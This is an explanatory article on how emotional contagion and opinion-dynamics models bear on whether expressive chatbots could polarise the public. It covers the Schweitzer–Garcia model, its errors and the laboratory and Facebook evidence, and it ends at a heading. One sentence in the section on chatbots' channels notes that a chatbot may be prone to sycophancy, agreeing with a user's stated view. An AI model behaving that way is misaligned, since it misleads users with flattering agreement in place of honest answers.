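# Can emotionally expressive chatbots polarise public opinion?

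## What do emotional contagion, polarisation and opinion dynamics mean?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another, and of the agreement or division that results. The social psychologist John French published one of the earliest mathematical models of this in 1956, and physicists, economists and computer scientists have since added many more. Most of the classical models include only opinions, and a person who hears what someone else thinks shifts their own opinion a little. A smaller group of models focuses on emotion, on the view that a furious or delighted message affects its readers whatever position it defends. Chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, can now produce such messages in very large numbers. Whether that could unite or divide the public depends on how feelings spread and how they affect opinions.

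### Valence, arousal and contagion

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated the person is. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, places every feeling on these two axes. Valence runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy, and arousal runs from sleep through alertness to frenetic excitement. Someone shouting at a referee has low valence and high arousal. Someone sitting alone the week after a funeral has low valence and low arousal, and someone dozing in the sun has high valence and low arousal. Russell calls such a state a mood when it lasts and is not about anything in particular.

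The map is too coarse to separate anger clearly from fear. Both are unpleasant and activating, so they lie close together on it, though they lead people to do very different things. A reader who responds to an angry post with fear has moved towards its writer on both axes but feels a different emotion.

Emotional contagion happens when one person's emotion moves towards an emotion that someone else has expressed. Face to face, much of it seems to be automatic, as people copy one another's expressions, voices and postures and come to feel alike. Written text has none of those cues, so contagion through text has to work by other means, such as imagining the writer's situation. Persuasion by argument is different because people change their minds for reasons that bear on the claim. For example, if a neighbour writes that she is furious that the council is closing the library, one reader may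 become angry too without changing their view of library budgets, while another may feel nothing but change their view after reading a table of costs.

The two can also be hard to separate because, Russell argues, people have no direct access to the causes of their basic feelings and must guess at them. Russell cites experiments by Winkielman and colleagues in which a feeling induced by subliminal stimuli appeared as a mood in some circumstances and as a liking for a drink in others. Irritation picked up from a news feed might turn into dislike of the policy under discussion in the same way, but extending a finding about drinks to politics is a large step that needs its own evidence.

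### Three meanings of polarisation

Suppose each person's opinion on an issue is a number from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). Consensus is a distribution of opinions with one narrow peak, and polarisation is a distribution with two separated peaks and few people in between. *How emotions drive opinion polarization* (Schweitzer, Krivachy and Garcia, 2019) uses the words this way. A consensus can be extreme, as when everyone's opinion is +5.

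*Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), distinguishes polarisation from extremeness, the average distance of opinions from the neutral point. The two are easy to confuse because psychologists use "group polarisation" to mean a rise in extremeness, in which a discussion group tends to move further in the direction its members already leaned. The members may agree more closely after the discussion than they did before it.

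Affective polarisation is dislike or hostility between political camps, regardless of how far apart their opinions are. It is tied more to people's party or social identity than to their views. When the distinction matters, the separation of opinions into two peaks is called ideological polarisation.

An invented example shows how freely these quantities can part company. Ten people belong to two parties, five to Red and five to Blue. Extremeness is the average distance from 0. Warmth is the average rating that people give the other party, from 0 to 100. For the spread of opinions, Starnini and colleagues offer a standard deviation scaled to the length of the opinion range, here 10 points:

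$$\text{spread}=\frac{2}{10}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the opinion of person $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean opinion and $N$ is the number of people. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the group is at each end of the scale.

| State of the group | Red opinions | Blue opinions | Spread | Extremeness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
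| Start | all −2 | all +2 | 0.4 | 2 | 50 |
| All move to one side | all +4 | all +4 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| Closer but colder | all −1 | all +1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Further apart but warmer | all −4 | all +4 | 0.8 | 4 | 70 |

When all ten people move to +4, they become twice as extreme but no longer disagree. In the "closer but colder" case, the distance between the parties' opinions halves, but each party likes the other much less. A finding that chatbots make people "more polarised" therefore means little unless we know which measure changed.

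The spread column measures how far apart people are, but not whether they form camps. Opinions scattered evenly along a continuous scale have a spread of about 0.58 and no peaks, whereas the group at the start has two clean peaks and a spread of only 0.4. Starnini and colleagues report that researchers agree on what minimal and maximal polarisation look like but have no standard way to rank the cases in between.

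### Why averaging ends in agreement

Much of the theory of opinion change rests on agent-based models, which simulate a population of individuals, called agents. Each agent has a few numbers (an opinion, perhaps a mood) and a rule for changing them in response to others. The researcher applies the rule repeatedly and examines the resulting distribution. Small changes to the rules or starting conditions can greatly alter the outcome, so *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, a review of such methods for conservation work, recommends these models more for exploring possible mechanisms than for predicting what real people will do.

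The simplest rule is repeated averaging. French proposed a version of it, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually including their own:

$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j(k)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is the opinion of person $i$ after $k$ rounds, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

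*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) works through a network of three people in a line, here called Ana, Ben and Carla. Ana and Carla each listen to themselves and to Ben, while Ben listens to all three. In each round, everyone adopts the average of the opinions they hear, including their own. If they start at −3, +1 and +5, they move to −1, +1 and +3 after one round, 0, +1 and +2 after two, and +0.5, +1 and +1.5 after three. The gap between Ana and Carla halves each round, and all three opinions converge on +1. Ben's starting opinion counts for three sevenths of the final one, and Ana's and Carla's count for two sevenths each, because more people listen to Ben.

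The result does not depend on these particular numbers. An average can never lie outside the range of the figures being averaged, so the highest opinion in a group cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Suppose that everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and that a chain of influence runs from each person to every other. In a group of $n$ people, each person's opinion after $n-1$ rounds is then a weighted average of all the starting opinions, with every weight above zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest of these weights. The new highest opinion includes at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the old lowest one, and the new lowest includes at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the old highest, so the gap between top and bottom is at most $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it was. Every further $n-1$ rounds shrink the gap by at least the same proportion, so it tends to zero.

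Proskurnikov and Tempo give the exact condition, which is weaker. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group always reaches agreement provided that at least one person's influence reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The size of the weights affects how quickly the group agrees and which opinion it settles on, but not whether it agrees. If people give no weight to their own opinions, the group may never agree. For example, two people who disagree and each fully adopt the other's view will keep swapping views for ever.

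Real societies stay divided, but in the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson found that one model after another ended in agreement. He asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", in which opinions split into two camps. One answer is that some people never change their opinions. If one person always stays at −5 and another at +5, a third who listens to both equally ends at 0, and the three never agree.

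Bounded confidence is another, more influential answer. People still average opinions, but only those within a fixed distance of their own. Suppose six people start at −4, −3, −2, +2, +3 and +4 and ignore anyone more than 2 points away. After one round, three are at −3 and three are at +3. They stay there because the two groups are more than 2 points apart. If they instead consider opinions up to 8 points away, all six reach 0 in one round.

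Separate camps can form even when opinions start out evenly spread. Starnini and colleagues describe two standard bounded-confidence models and give their thresholds for consensus on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs, and a large population reaches complete consensus if the confidence bound exceeds 0.5. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone updates at the same time by averaging all the opinions they hear that fall within the bound. The threshold is about 0.2 if each person hears a great many others, and 0.5 if the number of contacts stays limited as the population grows.

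Bounded confidence can explain how camps stay apart but not how they radicalise, because people still average their opinions and so never move outside the initial range. To explain radicalisation, modellers need a different rule, such as distancing, in which people move away from views they find too remote. Another option is directional updating, in which a favourable message moves listeners up the scale and an unfavourable one moves them down, whatever their current opinion. If two people at +2 talk to each other, averaging leaves them both at +2, whereas directional updating moves them both higher.

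These rules can be hard to tell apart in data. If someone at −2 hears a message at +3 and moves to −1, the shift fits both averaging and directional updating, so an experiment that records one shift after one opposing message can't distinguish between them. Schweitzer and colleagues' model differs more from the classical ones because its agents respond to one another's expressed emotions, not directly to one another's opinions.

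### Expressive chatbots and their three channels

An emotionally expressive chatbot is a program that converses in generated text or speech whose emotional tone an ordinary person would recognise, such as "Oh no, that's awful, I'm so sorry". A bank's program that lists an account balance does not qualify. The definition applies whether or not the program feels anything. Contagion does not require a sender who feels, either. Russell gives the example of a woman who is frightened by the film *Aliens* although she knows she is in no danger.

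Such a program can reach a public in three ways, each of which puts it at a different place in the network of influence. One is through a shared channel, such as a group chat or social media feed, where many people read the same text. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a long-standing counterpart in opinion modelling, Taylor's extension of the averaging model, in which people listen to one another and also to sources whose positions stay fixed, such as mass media. If every person is within reach of some source, directly or through others, the final opinions are weighted averages of the sources' positions. A single source draws everyone to its position, while several that disagree typically leave the public divided.

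In the private channel, the chatbot talks with each user separately, so the network splits into pairs of one user and one chatbot. The averaging model predicts agreement within each pair, but it doesn't predict whether users will agree with one another, because they never hear from each other. The chatbot is also not a fixed source here, because its replies depend on what the user has just written, and it may be prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated view.

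In the drafting channel, chatbots change the messages people send each other but not who is connected to whom. Someone writes a message with a chatbot's help, and the reader often does not know that a chatbot influenced its tone. People who have never used a chatbot can therefore receive a complaint that one softened or an insult that one sharpened.

The potential audience is very large. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. In October 2026, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). Adding the two figures would count many people twice, and neither measures how many conversations have emotional or political content. The figures are also relevant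 mainly to the private and drafting channels, because they do not measure how many automated accounts post in shared feeds or how many people read those posts.

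## How can shared emotion unite or split opinions?

In *An Agent-Based Model of Opinion Polarization Driven by Emotions*, Frank Schweitzer, Tamas Krivachy and David Garcia (2020) model agents that respond only to one another's expressed emotions. The agents' opinions can still gather in one camp or split into two. Schweitzer and colleagues released the model as a preprint in August 2019 and published the final version in the journal *Complexity* in April 2020.

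Schweitzer and Garcia built the emotional part of the model first, in *An Agent-Based Model of Collective Emotions in Online Communities* (2010), to explain outbursts of shared emotion online, such as the discussions after Michael Jackson's death. The later work added an equation for how shared emotion changes opinions.

### How messages create an emotional field

Each agent $i$ has a valence $v_i$, an arousal $a_i$ and an opinion. Arousal determines whether the agent writes a message, and valence determines whether the message is positive or negative:

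$$s_i=\begin{cases}s\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i) & \text{if } a_i\ge\tau_i\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's personal threshold and $s$ is the size of every message. A mildly annoyed agent and a furious one therefore have the same effect on readers once each is aroused enough to write. Writing returns the agent's arousal to zero.

The messages add to a shared emotional field, which has a positive part $h_+$ and a negative part $h_-$:

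$$\frac{dh_\pm}{dt}=-\gamma_h h_\pm+sN_\pm+I_\pm$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents posting positive and negative messages at that moment, and $\gamma_h$ is the rate at which old messages lose influence. $I_\pm$ is emotional content from outside the group. Schweitzer and colleagues leave this term out, but it could represent news reports or a bot's posts. The total field, $h=h_++h_-$, measures how much emotion agents have expressed recently. All agents read the same field, as in a group chat, so the model does not include friendships, followers or separate feeds.

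In the published simulations, $s$ is 0.6 and $\gamma_h$ is 0.7, so a message loses half its influence in about one unit of time. If each message adds 0.6 to the field when it appears, a steady field of 1.1 requires only about 1.3 messages per unit of time from the whole group of 100.

The field then acts on the readers' arousal:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=-\gamma_a a_i+h\,(d_0+d_1a_i+d_2a_i^2)+\text{noise}$$

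The first term makes arousal fade. The second raises it in proportion to the total field, so joyful and angry messages both make readers more likely to write. In the published simulations, arousal fades at a rate $\gamma_a$ of 0.9, and the coefficients $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. With these values and no noise, a field of 1.1 holds arousal at about 0.17. The agents' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, so only about 7% of them would write at that level unless noise raised their arousal. Above a field of about 1.4, arousal no longer settles, and an agent who has just written becomes more aroused until they write again, so emotional discussion can sustain itself.

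The sign of $d_2$ determines whether such an outburst can recur. If $d_2$ is negative, an agent that happens to become calm enough keeps getting calmer and never writes again. If it is positive, a calm agent can start writing again. When Schweitzer and Garcia simulated 100 agents, the group had a single burst of emotional talk with $d_2=-0.1$ and repeated bursts with $d_2=0.5$.

### When strong moods appear

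The equation for valence has a similar form:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\gamma_v v_i+h_\pm\,(b_1v_i+b_3v_i^3)+\text{noise}$$

The symbol $h_\pm$ stands for $h_+$ if the agent is in a good mood and $h_-$ if the agent is in a bad one. The first term makes moods fade, and the $b_1$ term strengthens them. With only these two terms, a mood would either die away or grow forever, depending on which term was larger.

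The cubic term keeps the mood from growing endlessly. Its coefficient, $b_3$, is negative, and the term has little effect on weak moods because the cube of a small number is tiny. With the published values ($\gamma_v=0.5$, $b_1=1$ and $b_3=-1$) and a field of 1, the cubic term subtracts 0.001 from a growth rate of 0.05 at a valence of 0.1, so the mood strengthens. At a valence of 0.9, it subtracts 0.73 from a growth rate of 0.45, so the mood weakens. The mood stops changing at a valence between these two.

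To find that point, set the rate of change to zero and ignore the noise. One solution is $v=0$. The others satisfy

$$v^2=\frac{b_1h_\pm-\gamma_v}{|b_3|\,h_\pm}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if $h_\pm>\gamma_v/b_1$, which is 0.5 with the published values. Below that level, every mood fades to neutral. Above it, the neutral mood is unstable, and a strong mood can sustain itself. The valence of that mood is about ±0.41 for a field of the same sign with strength 0.6, ±0.71 for strength 1 and ±0.87 for strength 2. Schweitzer and Garcia checked this by simulating 1,000 agents with a fading rate of 0.8, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The distribution of valences had one peak around neutral at a field of 0.25 and two peaks at 17.5.

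The two peaks depend on the modelling assumption that agents respond only to the field that matches their own mood. A cheerful agent who reads only furious messages becomes more aroused, but their cheerfulness fades at the same rate as if they had read nothing. Messages don't push a perfectly neutral agent in either direction. They therefore amplify a reader's existing mood, which falls short of emotional contagion. Random fluctuations can still help a common mood form. If $h_+$ is 1 and $h_-$ is 0.3, good moods persist and bad moods fade towards neutral, where fluctuations carry some agents into a good mood that the field then sustains.

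Schweitzer and Garcia also considered letting everyone respond to the difference between the two parts of the field, and acknowledged that they could only hypothesise about which rule was right. Garas, Garcia and colleagues (2012) used the difference in their model of chatrooms, in *Emotional persistence in online chatting communities*. Under that rule, if positive messages outnumber negative ones, everyone in the room gets the same upward push and their moods tend towards a single value. So whether a busy discussion in these models produces one mood or two can depend on which rule the modellers choose, regardless of how heated the discussion is.

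The published version describes its parameter values as chosen in line with an experiment, but almost all the emotional ones already appear in the 2010 paper. The experiment, reported in *The Dynamics of Emotions in Online Interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016), found a $b_1$ of about zero and a constant push $b_0$ of 0.14, whereas the model has a $b_1$ of 1 and no constant push.

### How the field changes opinions

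An agent's opinion $\theta$ usually lies between −1 and +1, with 0 as the neutral point. Leaving out noise, it changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\theta+\alpha_2\theta^2+\alpha_3\theta^3$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ pushes everyone in the same direction. When $\alpha_1$ is positive, an agent's slight leaning for or against grows stronger. When it is negative, the agent returns to neutral. A non-zero $\alpha_2$ adds a fixed bias towards one side. The coefficient $\alpha_3$ is negative and limits how extreme opinions become, just as $b_3$ limits moods.

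Emotion enters through two of these coefficients:

$$\alpha_1=c_1(h-h_{\text{base}}),\qquad |\alpha_0|=c_0\,h\,|\bar v|$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average valence of the group. The published values are $c_0=0.1$, $c_1=1$ and $h_{\text{base}}=0.1$. The direction of the constant push is a problem in both versions of the paper. For now, we assume that a good average mood pushes opinions up and a bad one pushes them down, as Schweitzer and colleagues intended.

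A town might argue online about whether to close its library. If the discussion is heated, $\alpha_1$ is large, and residents become more committed to whichever view they already lean towards. If most of the messages are also cheerful, $\alpha_0$ nudges all residents towards the positive opinion.

An agent's own valence does not appear in the opinion equation. Every agent has the same $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, so agents differ only in their current opinions and the random noise. If a miserable agent and a happy one start from the same opinion, they are equally likely to end up in the positive camp. The group can therefore split by both mood and opinion without the two splits dividing people the same way, so the model poorly describes a quarrel in which one camp is angry and the other is pleased.

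### When two opinions are stable

Suppose that there is no fixed bias, so $\alpha_2=0$. The rate of change is then

$$f(\theta)=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\theta-|\alpha_3|\theta^3$$

An opinion does not change when $f(\theta)=0$. If $\alpha_1$ is zero or negative, $f(\theta)$ never rises as $\theta$ increases, so it crosses zero exactly once and the group has one stable opinion.

If $\alpha_1$ is positive, the curve falls, rises and falls again. Its slope is $\alpha_1-3|\alpha_3|\theta^2$, which is zero at the two turning points $\theta=\pm\theta_c$, where

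$$\theta_c=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1}{3|\alpha_3|}}$$

At the upper turning point, $|\alpha_3|\theta_c^2$ equals $\alpha_1/3$, so the height of the curve is $\alpha_0+\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha_1\theta_c$. At the lower one, it is $\alpha_0-\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha_1\theta_c$. The curve crosses zero three times if the upper turning point is above zero and the lower one is below it, which happens when

$$|\alpha_0|<\tfrac{2}{3}\,\alpha_1\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1}{3|\alpha_3|}}$$

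The two outer crossings are stable, because an opinion slightly below either one rises towards it and an opinion slightly above falls towards it. The middle crossing is unstable, because an opinion on either side moves away from it. Having two stable opinions is called bistability. If the constant push exceeds the limit, the middle crossing and one of the outer ones disappear, and only one stable opinion remains.

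The table applies this condition with $\alpha_3=-5$, the value in the published simulations that ended in polarisation.

| Field $h$ | $\alpha_1$ | Stable opinions if average valence is 0 | Limit on $\lvert\alpha_0\rvert$ | $\lvert\alpha_0\rvert$ if average valence is 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | none | 0 | one neutral opinion |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | ±0.24 | 0.028 | 0.040 | one opinion if average valence exceeds about 0.7 in either direction |
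| 1.1 | 1.0 | ±0.45 | 0.172 | 0.110 | two stable opinions whatever the average valence |

With a field of 1.1, opinions can still split even when everyone shares the same mood. If average valence is +1, the stable opinions are about +0.49 and −0.38 instead of ±0.45, so the shared positive mood makes supporters somewhat keener and opponents somewhat milder.

More emotional activity makes it harder for a shared mood to remove the split between opinions. The push from the average mood grows in proportion to the field, but the push needed to leave only one opinion grows faster, roughly as the field to the power of 1.5. When the field exceeds about 0.59, no average valence between −1 and +1 is enough to leave only one opinion.

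The valence equation creates a further obstacle. At a field of 0.4, a single opinion requires an average valence of at least 0.7, but moods cannot sustain themselves unless the field of their own sign is above 0.5. If everyone is in the same mood, so that the whole field has one sign, and valence has settled at the level given by the equation, the push on opinions never exceeds about half the limit, however strong the field is. With the published values, the agents' own emotions can therefore remove one of the two opinions only briefly, for example when a heated discussion has died down but moods have not yet faded. A lasting effect would need a source of good or bad mood outside the discussion.

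### Why starting opinions matter

Bistability makes two camps possible, but whether both exist depends on where people start. With a field of 1.1 and an average valence of 0, the unstable point is at 0. If ten people start between +0.05 and +0.30, all ten move towards +0.45, so they agree more closely than before and hold a more extreme view. If five of them instead start between −0.30 and −0.05, the group splits under the same emotional field, with five people near +0.45 and five near −0.45.

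The average mood matters mostly to people who start near the unstable point that divides the two sides. In a cheerful discussion, with an average valence of +1, that point moves from 0 to about −0.12. A mild opponent who starts at −0.10 then ends up in favour, near +0.49, while a firmer one who starts at −0.20 stays opposed, near −0.38.

Schweitzer and colleagues simulated 100 agents for 100 units of time. They described the starting opinions as close together, but drew them from a normal distribution centred on 0 with, in their notation, a variance of 0.3. This is a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the opinions already covered most of the scale. Roughly half the agents started on each side of neutral, which is the situation most favourable to a split. With no fixed bias, the agents formed a positive and a negative camp. With $\alpha_2=2$, they again formed two camps, one much larger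 than the other. The positions kept fluctuating because the field rose and fell as agents wrote.

Other runs ended in consensus but are less informative about emotion. In one run with no fixed bias, all the agents gathered around the neutral opinion. According to the opinion equation, this happens when the field stays below the base level of 0.1, so the group agrees because hardly anyone is expressing emotion. The article lists no other difference in settings between this run and the first polarised one, so it is unclear why the results differed.

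In the other consensus run, $\alpha_2$ was 4 and everyone reached a positive opinion. A bias that large can produce this result by itself. If $\alpha_3$ is still −5 and the field is zero, the equation has a stable opinion at about +0.77 and an unstable point at only +0.03. Almost anyone who leans positive moves to +0.77, and a little random noise is enough to push neutral agents past +0.03. Neither run shows a shared mood uniting a divided group.

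### Mistakes in the derivation

Both versions of the paper wrongly state that a large positive $\alpha_0$ leaves only the negative opinion. In the equation, a positive constant raises every opinion, so only the positive one remains. With $\alpha_1=1$, $\alpha_3=-5$ and $\alpha_0=+0.5$, for instance, the only stable opinion is about +0.60. *An agent-based framework of active matter* (Schweitzer, 2018) contains the same error in an earlier account of the model.

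The slip led Schweitzer and colleagues to put a minus sign in the link between mood and opinion, $\alpha_0=-c_0h\bar v$. Taken literally, their equation makes a cheerful crowd adopt negative opinions and an angry crowd adopt positive ones. Deleting the minus sign gives the behaviour they describe. The error doesn't affect the condition for bistability, which depends only on the size of $\alpha_0$, but it would reverse a prediction about which camp will grow.

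Another error concerns the model's relation to bounded confidence. Schweitzer and colleagues drop the small and higher-order terms, assume that the mean opinion $\bar\theta$ has stopped changing, and arrive at

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\mu\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta),\qquad \mu=c_1h$$

They call this exactly the bounded-confidence dynamics, but the equation has no confidence limit. They also conclude that more emotional activity makes opinions converge on the mean faster. But $\mu$ is positive, so the equation describes a kind of distancing from the average view, in which anyone above the mean moves further up and anyone below it moves further down. At a field of 1.1, a gap of 0.1 between an agent and the mean doubles in about 0.6 units of time. Convergence would require $\bar\theta-\theta_i$ in the bracket.

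The full equation does behave this way near the neutral point, and the cubic term then stops the movement. So the simulations of polarisation are consistent with the mathematics, but the verbal explanation is not.

The prediction for very heated discussions depends on how Schweitzer and colleagues reduce the number of variables. They replace the average valence with $c_0\Delta h$, where $\Delta h=h_+-h_-$ is the difference between the two parts of the field. Average valence stays roughly between −1 and +1 however many messages people write, but the difference has no upper limit. If everyone is in the same mood, the difference equals the whole field $h$, so the push on opinions grows with the square of $h$ and eventually overtakes the limit for bistability.

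How soon a unanimous mood leaves only one opinion, if it ever does, depends on how one reads the formula. Schweitzer's earlier account uses the difference as the average valence, with a single constant in front. If that constant is 0.1, only one opinion remains once the field exceeds about 2.6. If $c_0$ appears twice, as the published equations literally imply, the field has to reach about 300. If the formula instead uses the actual average valence, a unanimous mood never removes the split at high activity. Schweitzer and colleagues write that intense activity with a very positive or very negative average mood probably leaves one opinion, but this follows only if the formula uses the difference, which is unbounded. The model can therefore predict either agreement or a lasting possibility of division for a unanimously furious crowd.

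The published version repeats the sign error, the claim about convergence and the substitution, but it corrects the denominator of a formula for the boundary between one and two stable opinions. When $\alpha_2$ is zero, the corrected formula reduces to the condition derived above.

Schweitzer and colleagues also state that emotions settle faster than opinions, so that moods drive opinions, which change more slowly. With their parameter values, this is true of a quiet group, where a mood loses half its strength in 1.4 units of time and an opinion in 6.9, but not of a heated one. If the whole field is positive and equal to 1.1, a disturbed good mood gets halfway back to its stable level in about 0.6 units of time, and a disturbed opinion in about 0.35. Opinions in this model would therefore change faster than moods at the level of activity that produces polarisation.

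### What follows from the equations and what was assumed

In the equations, a strong mood requires an emotional field above $\gamma_v/b_1$, and two opinions can coexist only if the constant push is below the limit. The same field can produce agreement or division, depending on where opinions start. These results are not obvious from the assumptions, and each would change predictably if measurements gave different coefficients.

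The central claim, that emotional activity polarises opinions, is an assumption made by setting $\alpha_1$ proportional to $h-h_{\text{base}}$ with a positive $c_1$. If $c_1$ were negative, $\alpha_1$ would fall as activity rose, and the same agents with the same moods would become more moderate. Schweitzer and colleagues chose a negative $\alpha_3$ partly because the opposite sign would make polarisation hard to explain, and they acknowledge that "the range of parameters was adjusted such that a polarization regime emerges". They point out that $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ nevertheless emerge from the agents' interactions and change over time. That is true of the size of these parameters, but Schweitzer and colleagues decided in advance that a more active group would have a larger $\alpha_1$.

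Schweitzer describes a large $\alpha_3$ as favouring consensus. At a field of 1.1, raising it from 5 to 20 moves the camps from ±0.45 to ±0.22, halving the distance between them, but two camps remain when the average mood is neutral. It also halves the limit on the constant push, to about 0.086, so an average valence of 1 would then be enough to leave only one opinion.

The published article contains no data on opinions. It suggests estimating the field from the number of comments in a forum, valence from the wording of the comments, and polarisation from likes and dislikes, the tone of posts or the links between users. Likes and dislikes would be a weak test because they allow only two answers, so a crowd with mild opinions clustered around neutral would still appear to have two sides. Tone is also a poor substitute for opinion, since testing the model means measuring emotion and opinion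 separately to show that one affects the other.

Emotion can divide a group in a model without a cubic term. *How Do Emotions Spread And Affect Decision-Making In Social Networks?* (Saxena and Tripathy, October 2026) describes a linear model in which people influence one another through a network. Each person's emotion is a complex number that combines valence and arousal, and it changes in response to the emotions of their contacts. Under certain stability conditions, everyone reaches the same emotion and the same opinion if no one receives additional emotional input. Separate groups form if each group receives its own input and the network is structured so that all members of a group receive the same total influence from each of the other groups.

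In Saxena and Tripathy's model, the division comes from the network and the inputs, whereas in Schweitzer and colleagues' model it comes from the instability of the neutral opinion. However, Saxena and Tripathy's opinion equation, as printed, does not explain why emotionally different groups would disagree, because once all opinions are equal, nobody's opinion changes, whatever their emotions. Their proof uses a slightly different matrix, which makes final opinions proportional to final emotions and so gives each group its own opinion.

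## Do emotions spread between people online as the model assumes?

The model by Schweitzer and colleagues assumes that emotional messages change readers' moods and make them more likely to write, and that this emotional activity changes opinions. Researchers have tested the first assumption in the laboratory and on several social networks. The second is harder to test, and most related experiments measure hostility between parties instead of opinions.

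### How reading and writing posts changes moods

Garcia and colleagues ran three studies with about 200 people, aged about 21 on average. In two of the studies, participants read real forum threads on subjects ranging from political quarrels to heartbreak, and rated their own valence and arousal after each thread. Three psychologists had classified the threads as positive, negative or neutral. In the third study, participants wrote posts and rated their feelings before and after.

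Moods faded quickly. On a scale from −1 to +1, valence returned towards a baseline of 0.06 at a rate of 0.37 per minute, so any departure from that baseline halved in under two minutes. Arousal faded slightly faster, towards a calm baseline of −0.44.

Positive threads raised readers' valence and negative threads lowered it. Setting the fitted rate of change to zero gives the valence at which this effect balances the fading of emotion. Someone who read only positive threads would settle at about +0.46, and someone who read only negative ones at about −0.35. Each kind of thread has only one such value, so its readers would end up in the same mood wherever they started. This is ordinary emotional contagion, which differs from the two self-sustaining moods in the model.

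The difference is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Garcia and colleagues gave each thread a score of +1, 0 or −1 and estimated a single reinforcement coefficient, $b_1$, for all threads. If positive threads strengthened good moods and negative threads strengthened bad ones, as the model assumes, the two effects would shift the estimate of $b_1$ in opposite directions and could cancel out. Cheerful people who read angry threads would provide a clearer test. In the fitted equation, their cheerfulness fades faster than it would after a neutral thread, but in the model it does not.

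The results for arousal fit the model better. Both positive and negative threads raised it. According to the fitted equation, someone who read only emotional threads would settle at an arousal of about −0.02. Participants had little wish to join a discussion when their arousal was below about 0, and the wish grew as arousal rose above that. An ordinary emotional thread therefore brings the average reader's arousal roughly to the level where the wish to join in starts to grow.

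Two findings did not fit the model. Writing a post calmed highly aroused participants but did not reset their arousal to zero, so they might write again sooner than the model's agents would. Garcia and colleagues also found no significant squared term in the arousal equation, while in the model the sign of that term determines whether outbursts can recur. No participant read another's posts, so the studies measured the steps of the feedback loop only separately.

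### The Facebook experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between friends on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each of these emotional posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

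Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The larger of these effects were only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so when positive posts were hidden, people wrote roughly one fewer positive word for every five participants.

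These numbers measure the effect of a company slightly changing the emotional mix of a feed. They do not measure how contagious an emotion is to someone who reads it, because the experiment removed only some of the emotional posts, and users could still see the removed posts on their friends' pages.

People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were hidden, and 0.3% fewer when negative posts were hidden. The model predicts both falls because emotional messages of either kind arouse readers. But it treats the two kinds as equally arousing, and positive posts were only about twice as common as negative ones, so the elevenfold difference is hard to explain.

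People who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words. This is easier to explain if readers respond to the balance of positive and negative messages, as in the chatroom model, than if they respond only to messages that match their own mood. The laboratory results also fit the first explanation better. Lasting emotional camps are therefore less likely than Schweitzer and colleagues' rule implies.

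### What word counts miss

Kramer and colleagues classified posts with LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists. One positive word was enough to make a post positive, so "I'm not happy about this" would count as positive. A post could also count as both positive and negative. Random errors like these would mostly make a real effect look smaller. But people may also copy their friends' words without sharing their feelings, which could look like emotions spreading. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words.

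Garcia and colleagues' writing study suggests that people's words reflect their feelings only loosely. They used another program, SentiStrength, to score 182 posts whose writers had reported their moods. Their fitted curve predicts that the program would rate 29% of posts as positive when the writer's valence was −0.5, and 51% when it was +0.5. With enough posts, the scores could therefore be used to detect a difference in average valence. However, they showed no detectable relation to arousal, which in the model determines whether people write at all.

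The experiment also caused an ethical dispute. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma wrote on behalf of the journal that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### Tests that left feeds alone

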